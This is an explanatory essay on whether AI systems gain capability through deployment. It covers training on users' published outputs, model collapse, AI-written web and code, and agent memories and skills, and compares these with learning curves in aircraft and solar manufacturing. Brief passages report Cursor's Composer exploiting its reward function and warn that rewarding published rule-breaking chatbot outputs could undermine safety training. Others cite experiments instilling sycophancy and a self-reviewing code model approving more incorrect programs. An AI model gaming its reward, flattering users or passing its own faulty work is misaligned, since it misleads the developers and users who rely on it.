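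Evidence of new ability comes mainly from cases where success depended on a result other than the user's approval, such as whether code ran or a customer bought a car. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a small model more than doubled its planning performance over five simulated releases, with a check on whether each plan worked. Heart reactions and clicks are easier to collect than working programs, but they can rise without the model gaining a new ability.

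## When users' published outputs train the next model

When users publish the model outputs that worked and developers scrape the web for training data, the next model learns from its predecessors' outputs with many of the failures left out. Cursor and Meta had to build systems to collect users' reactions, but here the reaction is the decision to publish. Anyone who scrapes the web can use it, including competitors of the company whose model wrote the text.

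In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues argue that users' published outputs have been training new models for years. GPT-3.5 learned from web data that included text people had made with GPT-3, and GPT-4 learned from text made with both. The researchers could not measure how much this helped OpenAI's models, so they simulated the process on a small model.

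### Five simulated releases

They started with Qwen3 4B, an open-weights model with about four billion weights, and generated 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of up to ten blocks. In Rovers, it directs up to five robots on Mars that take samples and pictures and send back the results. In Sokoban, an agent pushes up to seven boxes to their goals but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner may be stuck permanently.

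In each generation, the model attempted every task and a program checked whether each plan worked. The researchers kept the successful outputs, including the model's reasoning, and added them to those from earlier generations. When a task had several solutions, they kept the one with the shortest plan, since users also tend to prefer simple solutions. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on this collection, so only the collection passed from one generation to the next.

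The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks each generation solved, averaged over three runs.

| Domain | Original | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 148.6 | 142.0 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 206.6 | 192.3 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 196% |

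Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. The model learned more than how to format its answers. The original model's Blocksworld plans mostly had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth generation found many longer plans, with up to 35 steps. The model also became more consistent. The number of Rovers tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 1 to 105.

To see how much the selection mattered, the researchers repeated the Blocksworld experiment without discarding the failures. The fifth generation solved only 79.3 tasks, even though it had trained on 4,017 outputs instead of 356. Training without selection therefore produced about a quarter of the original gain (27 of 102 tasks), perhaps because the model adapted to the planning language and followed instructions more reliably.

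Although the researchers trained and tested on the same tasks, memorisation alone cannot explain the first generation's results, because that model had seen solutions to about 52 Blocksworld tasks and solved about 110. By the fifth generation, the collection covered 356 tasks, which could have included all 154 that the model solved. But the model failed on more than half of the tasks whose solutions it had seen, so it was not just reproducing them.

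The gains are also smaller than they look as percentages. The fifth generation still failed on about 85% of the Blocksworld tasks, although the simple method of putting all the blocks on the table and rebuilding the stacks solves every one. A stronger model might gain proportionally less, because it would start with fewer failures. The least realistic part of the experiment is that its checker never makes a mistake, whereas users publish plenty of answers that look right but are wrong.

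### Why training on successes is a form of RL

Cursor's policy gradient method multiplies the gradient for each output by that output's reward. REINFORCE is the basic version of this method. Suppose a model produces N outputs, and the reward is 1 for each of the N₊ outputs that users publish and 0 for the rest. The REINFORCE gradient is then

(1/N) Σ R ∇ log π(y | x) = (N₊/N) × [ (1/N₊) Σ₊ ∇ log π(y | x) ]

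where x is a request, y is the model's output, and Σ₊ adds up only the published outputs. The unpublished ones drop out because their reward is zero. The expression in square brackets is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on the published outputs would move the weights. The two methods therefore push the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. With 52 successes in 1,000 attempts, for example, the REINFORCE step is 0.052 times as large.

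The match is exact only when the outputs come from the model being trained, but the web also contains outputs from older models. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a weaker result for those older outputs, following a proof by Qin and Springenberg. Let u be the probability that the new model assigns to a recorded success, divided by the probability that the old model assigned to it. Because u is always at least 1 + log u, making the recorded successes more likely raises a lower bound on the new model's success rate. The bound is tight when the two models are the same (u = 1) and gets looser as they differ more.

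Researchers also use this kind of training on purpose. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists three methods, STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, that train a model on filtered model outputs. Leaving out the failures keeps training stable, because penalizing bad outputs can push their probabilities down without limit.

When the selection happens on the web, nobody has written down the reward. Cursor's engineers, by contrast, could inspect Composer's reward function and change it when the model exploited it. People publish outputs because they work, but also because they are funny, flattering or good for sales, and every published output earns the same reward of 1, whatever the reason. If users enjoy posting answers in which a chatbot breaks its rules, a developer who trains on those posts rewards rule-breaking. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a hidden reward could work against a model's safety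 training, and that biases in what people select could build up over generations of models.

### Model collapse and the effect of selection

Earlier experiments had suggested that models get worse when they learn from each other's output. In 2024, Shumailov, Gal and others, two of whom later worked on the planning study, reported an effect they called model collapse. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappeared from the models' output and the models' behaviour became much narrower.

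Sampling alone can make rare expressions disappear from later models. If a model uses an expression in one document out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not containing it. A new model trained only on that sample can't learn the expression, and neither can its successors.

Later work made collapse look less inevitable. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 papers, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Dohmatob and colleagues, which showed that mixing in real data can prevent it. Developers have such data because new pages don't erase the old human-written ones. *Context Collapse* reports a 2025 argument that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training set-ups. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) presents theoretical results that support common precautions,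 such as cleaning data and watermarking model output, but also show cases in which they fail.

These replies explain how a model could avoid getting worse. Selection could make it better. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe selection as a change in weighting:

share of the training data ∝ share of the model's output × probability of acceptance

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are right, and that users publish half of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they publish 25 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so 21% of the published answers are right. If each new model reproduced the published mix exactly and users kept publishing at the same rates, 57% of the next model's published answers would be right, and 87% of the following model's. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by five, the ratio between the two publication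 rates. If users published right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share of right answers would stay at 5%.

Real models copy imperfectly, so selection has to be strong enough to outweigh the errors that each round adds. It wasn't strong enough in experiments by Song and colleagues, who repeatedly trained code models on 5,000 of the models' own programs per round. They tried different ways of choosing the programs, but every version ended up worse than it began. Checking that programs compiled and met basic quality rules kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. Letting the model review its own code was less reliable. In the clearest case, it approved more and more programs while fewer of them were correct. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) also found a clear decline when a code model was trained on its predecessor's output for ten generations.

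The planning model probably improved because its checker tested whether a plan reached the goal. A compiler, by contrast, accepts any valid program, including one that gives the wrong answer. The planning researchers also restarted from the original weights each time and kept all earlier solutions, which may have protected the model from accumulating errors. They saw no sign of collapse over ten generations, but they don't know whether selection prevents it or only delays it.

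Roe and colleagues studied what happens to a model's personality when nobody selects the outputs used to train its successors. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, then trained a fresh copy of the initial model on each predecessor's output. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In the version closest to pretraining on web documents, a trait grew noticeably stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. Even these cases were fragile. Stronger traits usually came with less coherent text, and one "lucky" model ended up producing mostly emojis.

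Traits did grow reliably when the researchers trained models to prefer the latest model's answers over the original's, as long as each round continued from the previous round's weights. When each round restarted from the initial model, the effect mostly disappeared. This is only partly reassuring about developers who pretrain a new model from scratch, because the planning model improved despite restarting every time. Its growing collection of selected solutions carried the improvement forward, and a growing collection of selected web pages could do the same for a trait that users like. The experiments used small datasets and measured traits instead of skills, so they are weak evidence about how capability would change.

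### How much of the web and public code comes from models

A large share of new training material already comes from models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open web archive that developers use for pretraining. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of all pages, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained text that AI had written or edited. The overall share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

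Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, also sampled Common Crawl but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the figure was over a third. Both teams used the same detector, but Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes, added a second detector for English and left out very short pages. These differences in method probably explain much of the gap, but the share for English pages remains uncertain by a factor of about three.

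The share of AI text in actual training data could be higher or lower, because developers filter what they collect. AI text is less common on the sites they might value most. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. On the least connected sites, such as that of a dog-walking service in Louisville, the figure was 27.5%. The owner of such a site has good reason to publish text that attracts customers but may not check every statement in it, so selection for correct answers is probably weak there.

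Public code is a more promising source because programmers can run it. They often submit changes to a project as pull requests, which others can review before accepting. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), AI agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which tracks public projects, found signs of an agent on 32.5% of the pull requests it sampled.

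Other measures give quite different figures. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of coding agents in at least 72% of new projects, compared with 26% of older ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted individual saved changes, or commits. Among projects with at least one commit attributed to AI, the share of commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no mark. Searching only for the official account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have found 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that the study identified by combining methods.

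Programmers rarely revert an agent's code once they have committed it. Khosravani and Mockus found that programmers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For another agent, OpenHands, the figures were 1.38% for the agent and 1.03% for humans. Reverting so few commits removes almost nothing from the public record, so most of the selection must happen earlier, when programmers test and reject the agent's attempts or reviewers turn down pull requests. The commit record doesn't show how many wrong attempts programmers discard for each one they keep, and that ratio determines how much a later model could gain. This selection may also be getting weaker. Song and colleagues note that agents can now write code faster than people can review it, and that AI systems increasingly do the reviewing.

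None of these counts shows whether the text makes a new model better or worse. Testing that would require training two large models, one with the AI text and one without, and the detectors used to separate the text make mistakes. The experiments suggest that gains are most likely where people can check results exactly, as in programming and mathematics. But in those fields a developer can generate its own tasks and check the answers automatically, as in STaR, without any users. Under the definition of a deployment gain, published outputs then count only for what the developer would not have produced itself, or would have produced later. They are harder to replace when a result shows up only in real use, such as whether a change to a company's server stopped it from crashing.

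## Gains made around a fixed model

When a company's coding agent works out how to stop a server from crashing, the agent or an engineer can record the fix in a file that the agent reads before its next task. The company doesn't have to wait for a developer to train the fix into a new model. The model's weights stay the same, but its behaviour also depends on its context, which is everything it receives as input. Better context can make the system more capable, and so can better tools or more computation per task.

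These improvements often arrive together, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes three budgets: training, computation per decision, and the software that gathers, selects and stores context. To attribute a gain to one budget, an experimenter has to vary it and hold the other two fixed. Suppose an agent improves after an upgrade that includes a new model, longer reasoning and a memory. To find out what the memory added, the experimenter would have to run the new model with the same amount of reasoning and no memory.

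### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans and colleagues divide non-model gains into inference gains (extra computation), systems gains (tools and scaffolds) and asset gains (restricted data or equipment). As an example of an inference gain, they cite recursive self-aggregation, which let a four-billion-weight version of Qwen3 perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. Their systems gains include fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, although that changes the weights.

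The three types describe what someone added to the model, not where the idea came from, so a gain of any type may or may not come from deployment. Recursive self-aggregation came from deliberate research by people other than Qwen's developer. The complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in autumn 2025 was likewise deliberate research by people other than Claude's developer. A government that connects a model to data it already held is doing planned engineering. As with user logs, an improvement counts as a deployment gain when the lesson came from using the model, for example when an agent records why a task failed or an employee saves the prompt that finally worked.

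A lesson like this can spread well beyond the person who learned it. Outsiders can copy a scaffold as soon as someone describes how to build it, even though they cannot copy a proprietary model's weights.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point rise on a mathematics test and a ten-point rise on a coding test may represent different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, and C′ is the estimated computation that training would have needed to reach the new score without the enhancement, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

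Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds of this kind.

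Most of the enhancements reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, though some methods required 100 times as much compute for each answer. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and each applies to a particular kind of task. InstructGPT, for instance, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests.

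InstructGPT and Toolformer changed the model's weights. Among methods that left the weights fixed, putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, and asking the model to reason step by step gave a gain of over 9 on many benchmarks. A scaffold called LATS gave a gain of over 10 on a coding test, but it cost about 80 times as much to run, so the result does not show that LATS improves performance for the same money.

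### Skills written by people and by models

Newer experiments mostly report success rates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured the effect of skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates, that an agent can open when they seem relevant. It tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that gives the model its tools and files) on 87 tasks. With human-written skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

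Giving a model skills can raise its pass rate more than upgrading to a new version does. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% of tasks without skills and 53.1% with them, while Opus 4.8 passed 45.7% without skills. The gain from skills was about three times the gain from the upgrade. The difference was smaller for MiniMax, whose M2.7 model passed 18.1% of tasks without skills and 34.9% with them, while its successor M3 passed 29.7% without skills.

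The harness matters too, partly because it affects how well a model uses its skills. Without skills, Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in Claude Code (43.0%) as in OpenHands (42.1%). With skills, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. For GPT-5.5, by contrast, the gap between harnesses shrank from 4.7 points without skills to 0.8 points with them.

Skills helped most in natural science, where they added 28.8 points, and least in mathematics, where they added 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that models have seen fewer specialised scientific procedures during pretraining. The gain is unlikely to have come from the longer input alone, because standard-length skills added 21.5 points and the most comprehensive ones only 0.7. But the experiment had no control in which the model received irrelevant text of the same length. Skills made the results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example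 by prescribing a needlessly heavy procedure.

An agent in ordinary use first has to find a good skill. *SkillsBench* counted about two million public skills in spring 2026, including some duplicates, compared with 37,000 in January. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), much of the benefit disappeared when agents had to choose from a collection of 34,000 skills.

Models did badly when they had to write the skills themselves. In three combinations, agents that wrote skills and then attempted the tasks with only those skills had pass rates 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills at all. The agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, put effort into writing them instead of into the task, or followed advice that was wrong but confidently stated. An earlier round of the same benchmark, summarised in the survey *SoK* (2026), found a loss of only 1.3 points.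 The tasks have changed since then, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions, so the larger loss doesn't mean that models have become worse at writing skills.

The agents wrote these skills before they had solved the task, so they had no successful attempt to learn from. The test therefore provides little evidence about learning from use. The human-written skills don't show how much use contributes either, because many of them record what a professional knew before working with an agent.

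### Learning from the system's own work

Experiments come closer to deployment when the agent writes its notes after each task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email. One copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 attempts the task, another reviews the attempt for lessons, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. An ordinary program adds the entries to a playbook and removes duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. All three copies were the same model, so the lessons could not have come from a stronger one.

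In Ouyang, Yan and colleagues' *ReasoningBank* (2025), agents browsed websites in the WebArena benchmark and fixed software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. After each task, a model judged whether the attempt had succeeded and wrote down strategies or warnings. The agent looked up the most relevant of these before later tasks. On both benchmarks, the agent learned during the test itself, without access to correct answers.

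| Test and model | No memory | Best earlier memory method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 51.9% | 56.1% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% |

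On AppWorld, practising on separate training tasks first raised the result further, to 59.5%. Filling the context with solved training examples gave only 46.0%, so the lessons helped more than the raw examples did.

The agent could learn on AppWorld because it could see whether its code ran. Without a reliable signal, learning sometimes lowered its scores. In a test of labelling financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without a playbook and 67.3% when it built one without seeing the correct answers. When it saw the correct answer after each attempt, it scored 76.7%. On a second finance test, which involved calculations, its score improved in both conditions.

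Ouyang and colleagues found more tolerance for bad feedback. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on WebArena's shopping tasks. Simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% all led to similar success rates. However, the simulated judges made random mistakes, and a judge that keeps approving the same kind of mistake could do more damage.

An agent with a memory can also learn from its failures, unlike a developer who scrapes users' published successes. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5% of the time when it had lessons only from successful attempts, and 49.7% when it also had lessons from failed ones.

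Ouyang and colleagues also combined memory with more computation by letting the agent make five attempts and choose the best. Success on the shopping tasks rose from 39.0% to 42.2% with the extra attempts alone, to 49.7% with memory alone, and to 55.1% with both. The combined gain of 16.1 points was 2.2 points more than the sum of the separate gains.

### How long the gains last

A memory can lose its contents if the model keeps rewriting it. Zhang and colleagues observed this with an earlier method that rewrote the whole memory after every task. At one point the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. Their method avoids this by editing individual entries.

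Lessons also transfer to unfamiliar work, but weakly. In a test on kinds of websites that were new to the agent, memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct steps from 31.9% to 36.6%. The share of tasks it completed with every step correct, which is the test for success, rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

The notes help less if a stronger model can already do what they advise, but the *SkillsBench* results don't show a general decline in benefit as models improve. The benefit of the same skills fell from about 11 points with Opus 4.7 to about 8 with Opus 4.8, but rose from about 17 points with MiniMax M2.7 to 23 with M3. GPT-5.5 had the highest score without skills and still gained 15.8 points from them in the same harness.

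Notes that a model has written for itself are a different case, because they may suit that model in particular. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) found that learned contexts lost some of their value when moved from strong models to weak ones, whereas an upgrade moves them from a weaker model to a stronger one. *ReasoningBank* found similar gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash (8.3 points) and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.2 points), but each model built its own memory, so the result doesn't show whether notes keep their value after an upgrade.

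Whether a gain lasts probably depends on what the context contains. Qiu predicts that methods for selecting and arranging information will often lose value as models improve, while access to current information will keep its value. Qiu reports no experiments, but the prediction fits the history of step-by-step prompting, since reasoning models now work in steps without being told to. A note that a company's servers must restart in a certain order will stay useful, because a model can't learn that from general training. Goemans and colleagues similarly expect simple tools to add less as models improve, while complex arrangements of several agents may add more.

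### Abilities that users discover

Users showed that GPT-3 could reason step by step before researchers published papers on the technique. Many of them reached the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, includes 4chan posts from 2020 in which players had the game's characters work through problems such as arithmetic. It also includes Twitter posts from 17 July of that year. Nye et al. published work on the idea in 2021, as did Wei et al. and Kojima et al. in 2022.

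In *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, an early user described getting GPT-3 to add up a list by using one copy to return the first number and another to keep the running total. The user almost gave up several times while looking for the right prompts, and a reader who tried similar prompts got much worse results. Another commenter warned that the most widely shared examples would be those that best hid how much of the work the human was doing.

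These users got more out of GPT-3 than its developer had demonstrated, without any change to its weights. Researchers published the method within two years, so deployment gave a head start, perhaps a small one. The reading list shows that the posts came first, but not whether the researchers had learned from them.

In autumn 2026 people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The work took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model transcribed the letter from a blurry scan, its only source, and then broke the code. Satoshi Tomokiyo,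 who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

In these cases the new models probably mattered more than anything users had learned about prompting. A tester at Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had spent months trying to get other frontier models to solve an important cipher, without a verified solution. The tester then gave Claude Fable 5.1 a goal, some encouragement and a few simple constraints. Schneier (2026) reports in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that the model solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, although one of his readers linked to an attempted refutation. Older models already had some of this ability. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, could solve selected examples of simple ciphers from old postcards.

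Training had therefore given GPT-6 Astra the ability to break Napoleon's cipher before Church uploaded the scan. Church chose the problem and checked the answer. The result showed something useful about the model, but it wasn't a capability gain from deployment, because the model could have done the same on the day of its release.

A memory built up through use, by contrast, can give a system an ability it did not have at release. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the same weights could have done the task with only the information and tools that existed on release day. If so, the developer might have found the ability by trying the right problem with the right prompt. Developers cannot try every problem and prompt, but more testing makes a surprise less likely. Goemans and colleagues accept this limit and suggest testing what someone with given resources could get from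 a model in a given time.

If success depends on what a system learns after release, no test before release can measure it directly. Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena with its memory switched off would miss everything that ReasoningBank later added. The developer could simulate a deployment to estimate how fast such a memory improves results, but couldn't know what the memory would contain, since that depends on each customer's work.

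## What experience curves and search engines show about gains from use

Economists began trying to separate learning through use from learning through research decades before language models existed. Aircraft factories and solar-panel makers left far better records than any AI developer has published, but even those records rarely show what caused an improvement.

### Wright's law and two kinds of learning

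In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its number in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. In terms of performance, Wright's law is

performance = A × X^b

where X is cumulative output, A is the performance of the first unit, and b determines how fast performance improves. Performance could be the number of planes built per million hours of labour. Cost is the inverse, so when cumulative output doubles, performance is multiplied by 2^b and cost is divided by it. Engineers still forecast with this curve. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to parts of fusion power plants.

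*Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gives the classic figure from aircraft assembly, where the fourth plane needed only 80% as much direct labour as the second. If the second plane took 100,000 hours, the fourth would take 80,000 and the eighth 64,000. Performance rises by 25% with each doubling, so b is about 0.32. Going from the second plane to the fourth saves 20% of the labour, but after the thousandth plane, the same percentage saving takes another thousand planes.

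Kenneth Arrow turned this pattern into an economic theory in 1962 and called it learning by doing. One of his examples was the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. VoxEU's *How we create and destroy growth* credits Dasgupta and Stiglitz with later noticing that this kind of learning can lead to monopoly. If firms keep part of what they learn to themselves, the leading firm can cut its prices, take customers from its rivals and learn faster still, until it has the whole market. The data flywheel is the same argument with usage data in place of production experience.

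In 1982 Nathan Rosenberg described a different process, learning by using. Some properties of a complicated product only become clear after customers have used it for years. Airlines learned how long a jet engine could safely run between overhauls, and manufacturers learned which planes they could lengthen to carry more passengers. Some of these lessons changed later designs, while others only changed how people operated existing products. A user's correction to an AI can likewise be used to train a new model or saved as a note for the existing model to read.

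AI deployment resembles Rosenberg's process more than Wright's. An aircraft factory gets better at building planes by building them, but a developer that runs another copy of a finished model gets no practice at training models. It does get practice at running them cheaply, which counts as a gain in capability when capability is measured at a given cost.

### Why an experience curve does not reveal its cause

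An experience curve can fit perfectly even when nobody has learned anything from production. The economist Devendra Sahal showed why. Suppose that cost falls at a constant rate m and cumulative output grows at a constant rate g:

cost = C₀ e^(−mt) and X = X₀ e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for the time t and substituting it into the first gives

cost = C₀ (X / X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. For example, if cost falls by 10% a year and cumulative output grows by 40% a year, cost will fall by 19.5% with each doubling of cumulative output. This would be true even if all the savings came from university research that had nothing to do with the factories.

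The two explanations make different predictions only when the growth of output changes. Suppose a government buys enough of the product that cumulative output grows as much in one year as it normally would in two. If experience causes the savings, costs will fall by 19% that year. If progress simply comes with time, they will fall by the usual 10% despite the extra purchases.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several such laws on 62 technologies, from aluminium to beer. For each past year, they fitted the laws to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did best, but a steady time trend did almost as well because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A model by the economist William Nordhaus, which included both time and cumulative output,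 fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) shows that cumulative output grows more smoothly than output itself, which limits how much fluctuations in production can help an analyst. If a factory that has made 10,000 units makes 500 one month and 300 the next, its monthly output drops by 40%, but its cumulative output still rises by 5% and then by 3%, which barely shows as a break in the trend.

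Causation can also run the other way, because a cheaper product attracts more buyers. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains the problem with another model by Nordhaus. Suppose outside research cuts costs by 5% a year, and producers learn nothing from their own work. Suppose also that demand would grow by 5% a year at constant prices, and that each 1% cut in price adds another 1%. Output then grows by about 10% a year. Dividing the 5% fall in cost by the 10% growth in output gives b = 0.5, an apparent saving of 29% per doubling, although the true effect of experience is zero.

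AI has the same problem, since people use better models more. Benchmark scores plotted against the number of requests served would probably look like a clear experience curve, regardless of what caused the improvement.

### Adding research as a second factor

An obvious remedy is to measure research as well. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes learning by research, which depends on the research budget instead of on production. A two-factor learning curve includes both:

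cost = C₀ × X^(−b) × R^(−c)

R is cumulative research spending, and C₀ sets the starting level. Doubling R while output stays the same divides cost by 2^c.

The equation works well when research and output follow different paths, but the two usually grow together. If both double every two years and cost falls by 20% each time, the data fix only the sum, b + c = 0.32. An analyst could set b to 0.32 and c to zero, or the other way round, and get the same fit. In real data the two paths differ slightly, so b and c can be estimated separately, but small changes to the equation can alter the estimates a lot. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of renewable energy in which adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience.

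Research and output also affect each other. In a study of a large chemicals producer by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, cost reductions tracked output most closely for products on which the company had run specific research projects. A company has more reason to study how to cut a product's costs when it makes a lot of it. The two-factor curve would credit those savings to research, although the company might not have done the research without the production, and better data on budgets would not fix this.

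### What wartime production showed

A sudden change in demand unrelated to price avoids much of the problem. One occurred in the United States during the Second World War, when battlefield needs made military production soar, level off and then fall.

In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina reports that the first five production B-17 bombers, delivered from Boeing's Seattle plant in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. An ordinary experience curve fits these data well, with a saving of 27.9% for each doubling of cumulative output. But when Boeing cut production, the hours rose to 21,357 in December 1944. Workers could hardly have lost that much skill in four months, although the plant was also switching to a new bomber. Mishina concluded that cumulative output had not caused the savings.

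By contrast, the labour needed to build each of Ford's M-20 armoured cars kept falling more or less continuously, even though monthly production peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. This is only one product, so it doesn't settle the matter.

Lafond and colleagues collected three large datasets: 152 monthly series on labour in aircraft, ship and vehicle production, unit costs for more than 500 military products, and price indices for army contracts. They estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with growth in cumulative output and how much with a steady trend over time. In the labour data, hours per unit fell by 6.6% a month while cumulative output grew by 20.1%. Each 1% of growth in cumulative output was associated with a 0.217% fall in hours per unit, so experience accounts for 0.217 × 20.1 = 4.4 points of the monthly fall, or two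 thirds of it.

| Dataset | Fall in cost per month | Share due to experience | Share due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 0.8% | 40% | 60% |
| Army contract prices | 0.8% | 46% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down* (2022), attributes the fall in costs to experience and a time trend in roughly similar proportions. This is the best evidence that production experience lowers costs, but the exact split is less secure. When each category could have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared in the contract data but remained in the data on labour hours. The split also depends on how much experience firms are assumed to have had before the war, though the time trend's share stayed below about 70% under all plausible assumptions.

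"Experience" in this study means anything that grows with a product's output. Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research spending for each product, so research that expanded along with production may be counted in the experience share. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in bulk, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months and have less time to learn from each one.

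### How solar panels got cheaper

The cost of solar modules fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity from the 1970s, a textbook experience curve. Engineers know what determines the cost of a module, so one can also analyze the decline by starting from the product instead of the production figures. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) uses an equation that relates the cost per watt to physical quantities and prices, such as the thickness of the silicon and the share of sunlight that the module converts. The paper then calculates how much each change contributed to the fall in cost from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012.

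When several things improve together, their separate effects do not add up to the total, as in the earlier example of research and use. Kavlak and colleagues make the contributions sum to 100% by crediting each change in proportion to its logarithm, weighted by the costs it affects. Higher efficiency contributed the most, at 23%, followed by cheaper non-silicon materials at 21%.

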